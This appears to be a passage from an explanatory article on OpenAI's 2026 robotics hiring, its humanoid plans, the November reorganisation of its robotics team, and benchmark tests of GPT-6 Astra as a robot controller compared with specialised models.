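A company that designs its own actuators can choose the compromises in them rather than accept a manufacturer's, and can change a joint if a model controls it poorly. 虎嗅网 added that play in the gears affects precision and that overheating can change how a joint behaves after hours of work. OpenAI was also hiring engineers to build rigs that would measure the actuators' torque, efficiency, temperature and endurance.

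Guy Hoffman, a mechanical engineering professor at Cornell University, read all 27 postings for Business Insider. He concluded that OpenAI was assembling a team to design its own robot, according to 钛媒体. References to batteries and laser rangefinders hinted at a cordless mobile robot, though he could not tell whether it would have wheels or legs. He saw few electronics jobs and expected OpenAI to buy standard cameras, microphones and laser sensors. If so, its plans had narrowed since January 2025, when Maginative expected OpenAI to develop custom sensors too.

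The first robotics team had worked around errors in Dactyl's simulator by adding random variation. For the new team, OpenAI advertised for a *Simulation Realism Engineer* to measure such errors and reduce them by adjusting friction, mass and contact between objects. The engineer would check the results using teleoperation and real hardware. The two approaches can work together, because a more accurate simulator needs less random variation.

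### Preparing to manufacture

OpenAI was thinking beyond a single prototype. In *Technical Commodity Manager*, a job posting for a supply-chain specialist, it called itself "a growing hardware company". The new hire would first find parts for research, then help introduce a product, and finally prepare for "high-volume manufacturing". Another posting, *Technical Program Manager, Actuators*, was for a manager who would take actuator designs from early goals to "production readiness".

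The same postings show that the team still had much to build. OpenAI warned supply-chain candidates, "You won't be inheriting a mature system", and expected the new hire to help set up basic purchasing and supplier records. It had already advertised for a founding supply-chain manager in 2025, in its *Supply Chain Lead, Robotics* posting.

钛媒体 took the absence of production targets as a sign that the robots were mainly for collecting data and that OpenAI might never sell them. But job postings seldom contain production targets, and a company that wanted only data would have little need for high-volume suppliers. It would have even less need for a designer to create the "visual identity" of its "robotic products", a job OpenAI advertised in *Lead Industrial Designer, Robotics*. OpenAI could still have wanted the data first and a product later.

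### Kalinowski's doubts about humanoids

In May 2026, two months after leaving OpenAI, Kalinowski told Lenny's Newsletter that humanoids were still "advanced prototypes". She was speaking about the whole industry, not OpenAI's machine. She said companies first had to show that the robots worked at all, and then make them cheaper, safer and easier to manufacture. The robots also had to run day after day without constant repairs.

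Kalinowski's main safety concern was a large, strong robot working beside people. Some Chinese humanoids come with instructions to stay at least three feet away, and she expected most robots strong enough for useful work to carry a similar warning. The force of a collision depends on both the moving arm and the motor spinning inside it, so the choice of gears also affects safety. A soft surface spreads the impact over a longer time. She praised 1X's NEO humanoid for shifting weight from its limbs towards its body.

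Kalinowski was also worried about the supply of robot parts. Most robot motors use magnets to turn a rotor. Raw material has to be obtained and processed into magnets, which are built into actuators and then fitted into a robot. Over 25 years, American companies had moved much of this work to China, Japan and Korea, and Kalinowski acknowledged that she had taken part in moving it. She said the United States did not yet have "great actuator companies".

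The cost figures support her concern. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and China refines about 90% of the rare-earth magnets inside them, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. OpenAI's custom actuators would reduce its dependence on actuator makers but not on magnet suppliers. If magnets became scarce, its engineers could redesign the motors around other materials, though Kalinowski warned that the new motors might be larger and less efficient.

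### Safety around people

OpenAI recognised that its robots could be dangerous and advertised for a *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* to "define and lead" its product safety strategy from the earliest stages of development. The engineer would identify hazards, decide how to reduce them and assemble evidence that a robot was safe enough to use. OpenAI preferred candidates who knew standards such as ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots. It offered a salary of $381,000 to $423,000, compared with $185,000 to $268,000 for a firmware lead.

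The firmware lead would work on the software closest to the motors. The duties in OpenAI's *Firmware Lead, Robotics* posting included fault detection, backup systems and watchdogs, which are timers that step in when a program stops responding. The robot also needed a "safe state" to enter after a fault. For an arm fixed to a table, that can mean stopping the motors and holding the joints with brakes. But a walking humanoid has to keep its balance, so it could fall onto someone if it stopped suddenly.

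OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety policy for its robots. In mid-August 2026, it was still advertising for a lead safety engineer, two and a half months after Altman began publicly recruiting people to manufacture the robots.

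## Why did OpenAI dissolve the separate team in November 2026?

OpenAI said it had found that its newest general-purpose models could control robots, so its robotics researchers would make faster progress alongside the people building those models. Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, make this explanation believable. But Astra was slow, expensive and poor at delicate work in those tests, so the results are a stronger argument for combining the research groups than for giving up specialised robot models. OpenAI was also under pressure to reduce its losses, and a merger may have helped.

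### Disbanded or merged?

Shao first reported the changes in Fortune on 13 November. The robotics researchers had joined OpenAI's main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff had moved to Applied, a larger organisation under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said they reflected its commitment to robotics.

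Michelle Fradin said that OpenAI had "merged, not disbanded" the team. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the company was still working on robotics and had 15 related jobs open, according to 智东西's *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (2026). OpenAI had more than 800 vacancies in all.

Both descriptions fit the facts, because the second robotics team no longer existed as a unit but its work continued. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI had stopped robotics research altogether. The change seems to have come late, because Shao found an empty booth that OpenAI had booked for that week at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin.

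The merger also split the team, so the researchers who train the AI and the engineers who build the robot now report to different executives, although the two jobs depend on each other, as the first robotics team found with Dactyl.

### From Sora to Astra

OpenAI told Shao that at the start of 2026 its researchers expected to make the most progress in robotics by building on video models such as Sora. Astra and other general-purpose models then proved able to control robots directly, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for moving the researchers.

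Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had heard about the reorganisation before Fortune reported it. He thought it meant OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, a company improves one general model and applies it to robots, much as it already does for coding or legal work.

The timing supports OpenAI's account. In its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promoted the model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. Astra was also unusually good at 3D modelling, which led people to wonder whether it could control robots, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It could, though this was hard to predict from earlier models. GPT-5.5 did far worse than Astra on the same robot tasks in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026).

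But OpenAI did not change course immediately. On 19 September, more than two weeks after Astra's release, it was advertising 27 robotics jobs. Many were for people to design motors, gears and safety systems, which a robot needs no matter how clever its AI is.

### How a general-purpose model controls a robot

The model receives an instruction and an image from the robot's camera, then outputs the next movement as a target position for the gripper or a short program that calls ready-made commands, such as "find the cup" or "close the gripper". Ordinary software works out the joint angles for that target, and a much faster controller runs the motors. The model then checks a new image and tries again if the movement failed.

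Engineers can give the model more or less of this work. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at several levels, starting with direct motor commands.

Nvidia's ASPIRE software shows how a model can learn from its failures. The software records what the robot recognised, which grasps it considered, the path it took and any collisions. If the robot drops a cup, an AI agent searches the record for the cause, edits the control program and runs it again. ASPIRE saves successful methods for use in later tasks. After switching to Astra, Nvidia's researchers reached 99% success on an 80-task benchmark overnight, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026).

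A specialised robot model produces the movements itself. One common type, the vision-language-action model, takes an image and an instruction and outputs numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Williams explained that Google built the first such model, RT-2, in 2023 by training an existing language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. So a specialised model may well begin as a general-purpose one.

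The extra training requires robot data, which is scarce, but it can produce a smaller, faster model. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs about 15 times a second on a computer the robot can carry, according to topicqueue's *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot*.

### Results in simulation

Nvidia's Astranomy study tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The tasks test whether a model can recognise objects, understand how they relate to one another and follow a procedure. Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts when it ran as an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in 66.3% when it controlled the arm directly. Lakeside, the best specialised model on the leaderboard, scored 51.0%. These figures come from Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026), an AI-written article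 with a human reviewer.

The agent's success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than direct control's, but it cost an average of $36.40 per attempt, compared with $1.96 for direct control. Including failed attempts, each completed task cost about $49 with the agent and $3 with direct control.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) separately tested Astra on the same benchmark and reported scores of 57.1% on a standard budget and 69.2% on one ten times as large. Both scores are above Lakeside's, so Astra's lead does not depend on Nvidia's set-up, although the size of the lead does. The comparison did not equalise computing costs, which favours a large model that can run for a long time on each task.

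Astra's scores varied even more from one benchmark to another. It succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts at tasks that required a robot to remember what it had seen, against 60.8% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). *An Unexpected Robot Policy* recorded only 22.48% on the 42 tasks in RoboDojo. Astra still beat 40 publicly available models there, but had serious trouble with precise movements and coordination. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reported a similar spread, from 76% on a two-armed benchmark to about 19% on another.

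Not every general-purpose model could do this, even in November. In *ManipScope* (2026), Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better on some tasks and worse on others. Both Astra models failed all five attempts to lift a pot onto a pad, which Claude Opus 5.5 managed twice.

A humanoid is harder to control than an arm because it also has to walk and use two hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Across ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

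GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at housework, getting only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 combined attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Artificial Analysis published these results on 25 November, after the reorganisation, so they cannot have prompted it.

### Paint and puzzle pieces

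The best-known demonstration used a real robot arm that cost about $150. Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra the arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra painted the bridge five times, and the results improved greatly. This was impressive for a model without specialised robot training, but painting suits such a model because the paper stays still while it thinks, and a line a few millimetres out of place does not ruin the picture.

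Fitting parts together leaves less room for error. In a test reported in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. With so few attempts, its true success rate on the puzzle could be from about 1% to 32%, but the gap between the two tasks is very unlikely to be luck. Blanco's *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (2026) described the same weakness in robot-arm tests published by Robocurve, where Claude Fable 5.1 also failed at precise work.

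A person fits a puzzle piece largely by touch, easing off when it catches and shifting it slightly until it drops in. To do the same, a robot needs force control, measuring how hard it is pushing and adjusting many times a second. A model that sends a position and waits for the next image may jam the piece before it can react. A local controller can make those adjustments, but someone still has to build and tune it for the robot.

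Astra also struggled with everyday desk items. Techkoll reported on a test with two robot arms and five tasks, in which Astra fully completed seven of 100 attempts and MolmoAct2, a specialised model, completed none. Astra's average score, which included credit for partial progress, was 46, compared with 12 for MolmoAct2, but neither model was close to being useful.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reported better results on a real two-armed robot. Astra picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software, and cost about $5 an attempt. However, Toropov did not compare it with a specialised robot model. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reported that Astra's unsafe actions halted trials on real hardware.

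### Too slow for a production line

In the Astranomy study, a direct call to Astra took 18.56 seconds on average, long enough for Cosmos 3 Edge to run about 280 times. A BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load each part, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), so two calls to Astra would use up the whole cycle before the robot had moved. 数智前线 also described a test in which Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder.

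The same problem appears in walking. When Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, it kept the robot going for only five seconds, 机器之心 reported.

Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on a robot. Faster models would help, but robots would probably still need a small model on board in case they lost their internet connection to the data centre. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

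### Do robots still need specialised models?

For now, the two kinds of model often work best together. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared Astra alone with Astra combined with specialised models and controllers, and the combinations did better overall in several of the object-handling tests. In another experiment, having Astra check a specialised model's proposed movements before the robot made them raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83%, 数智前线 reported.

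These results count against the claim that a general-purpose model makes specialised ones unnecessary. They do not undermine the reorganisation, though, because OpenAI can train small, fast robot models inside its main research group. It might do so more easily there, with Astra to write simulations and sort training data.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, raised a different difficulty. By O'Shei's summary of his view, companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those workplaces that general datasets cannot reproduce. A model may be able to identify a gearbox but lack data on how one factory's parts stick in their trays. If Tedrake is right, OpenAI needs robots working in real workplaces, whoever its researchers report to. The data collectors in its San Francisco lab were recording household tasks, which would be of limited help in a factory.

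Other companies kept investing in specialised models. In the months before the reorganisation, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a dedicated model for controlling a robot's whole body, 虎嗅网 reported. The contrast with OpenAI is limited, because the original Gemini Robotics paired a model for images and language with a smaller one for movement, according to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026). Figure, OpenAI's former partner, planned to use up to 100,000 AI chips to train robot models, 虎嗅网 reported.

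Nvidia backed both approaches. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced Nvidia's specialised GR00T 2 model at CoRL and promoted using general-purpose agents to write robot code. Nvidia sells chips to both camps, so it has little reason to choose between them.

### The pressure to save money

OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter. Shao wrote that it was trying to raise more money and preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and OpenAI had since dropped Sora's video app and other projects to free computing power for more profitable work. A separate robotics team with its own labs and no product was an obvious place to save money.

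But Altman's instruction cannot explain the decision by itself, because OpenAI expanded its robotics work after he gave it. In 2026 the company leased the Richmond warehouse, advertised for more robot engineers and confirmed that it would build a humanoid. Astra's abilities and the approaching listing were both newer. The two motives are compatible, because if one model can serve office workers and robots, OpenAI has less reason to pay for a second research programme.

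OpenAI's spending would help show which motive mattered more. If it mainly wanted to use Astra's abilities, it should keep collecting robot data, keep training its general-purpose models on it and give the former robotics researchers enough computing power to continue. If it mainly wanted to save money, it would be more likely to cut the data-collection shifts, leave the Richmond warehouse idle and move hardware engineers to the smart speaker. A delay to the humanoid would be weaker evidence, since hardware projects often run late for technical reasons.

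The early signs were mixed. In mid-November, OpenAI was still developing the humanoid and aiming for a first demonstration in 2027. It was still advertising robotics jobs at up to $485,000 a year, according to 虎嗅网. But Schnurr counted 15 openings, compared with a count of 27 in September. OpenAI may have filled or withdrawn some jobs, and the two counts may not have covered the same roles.
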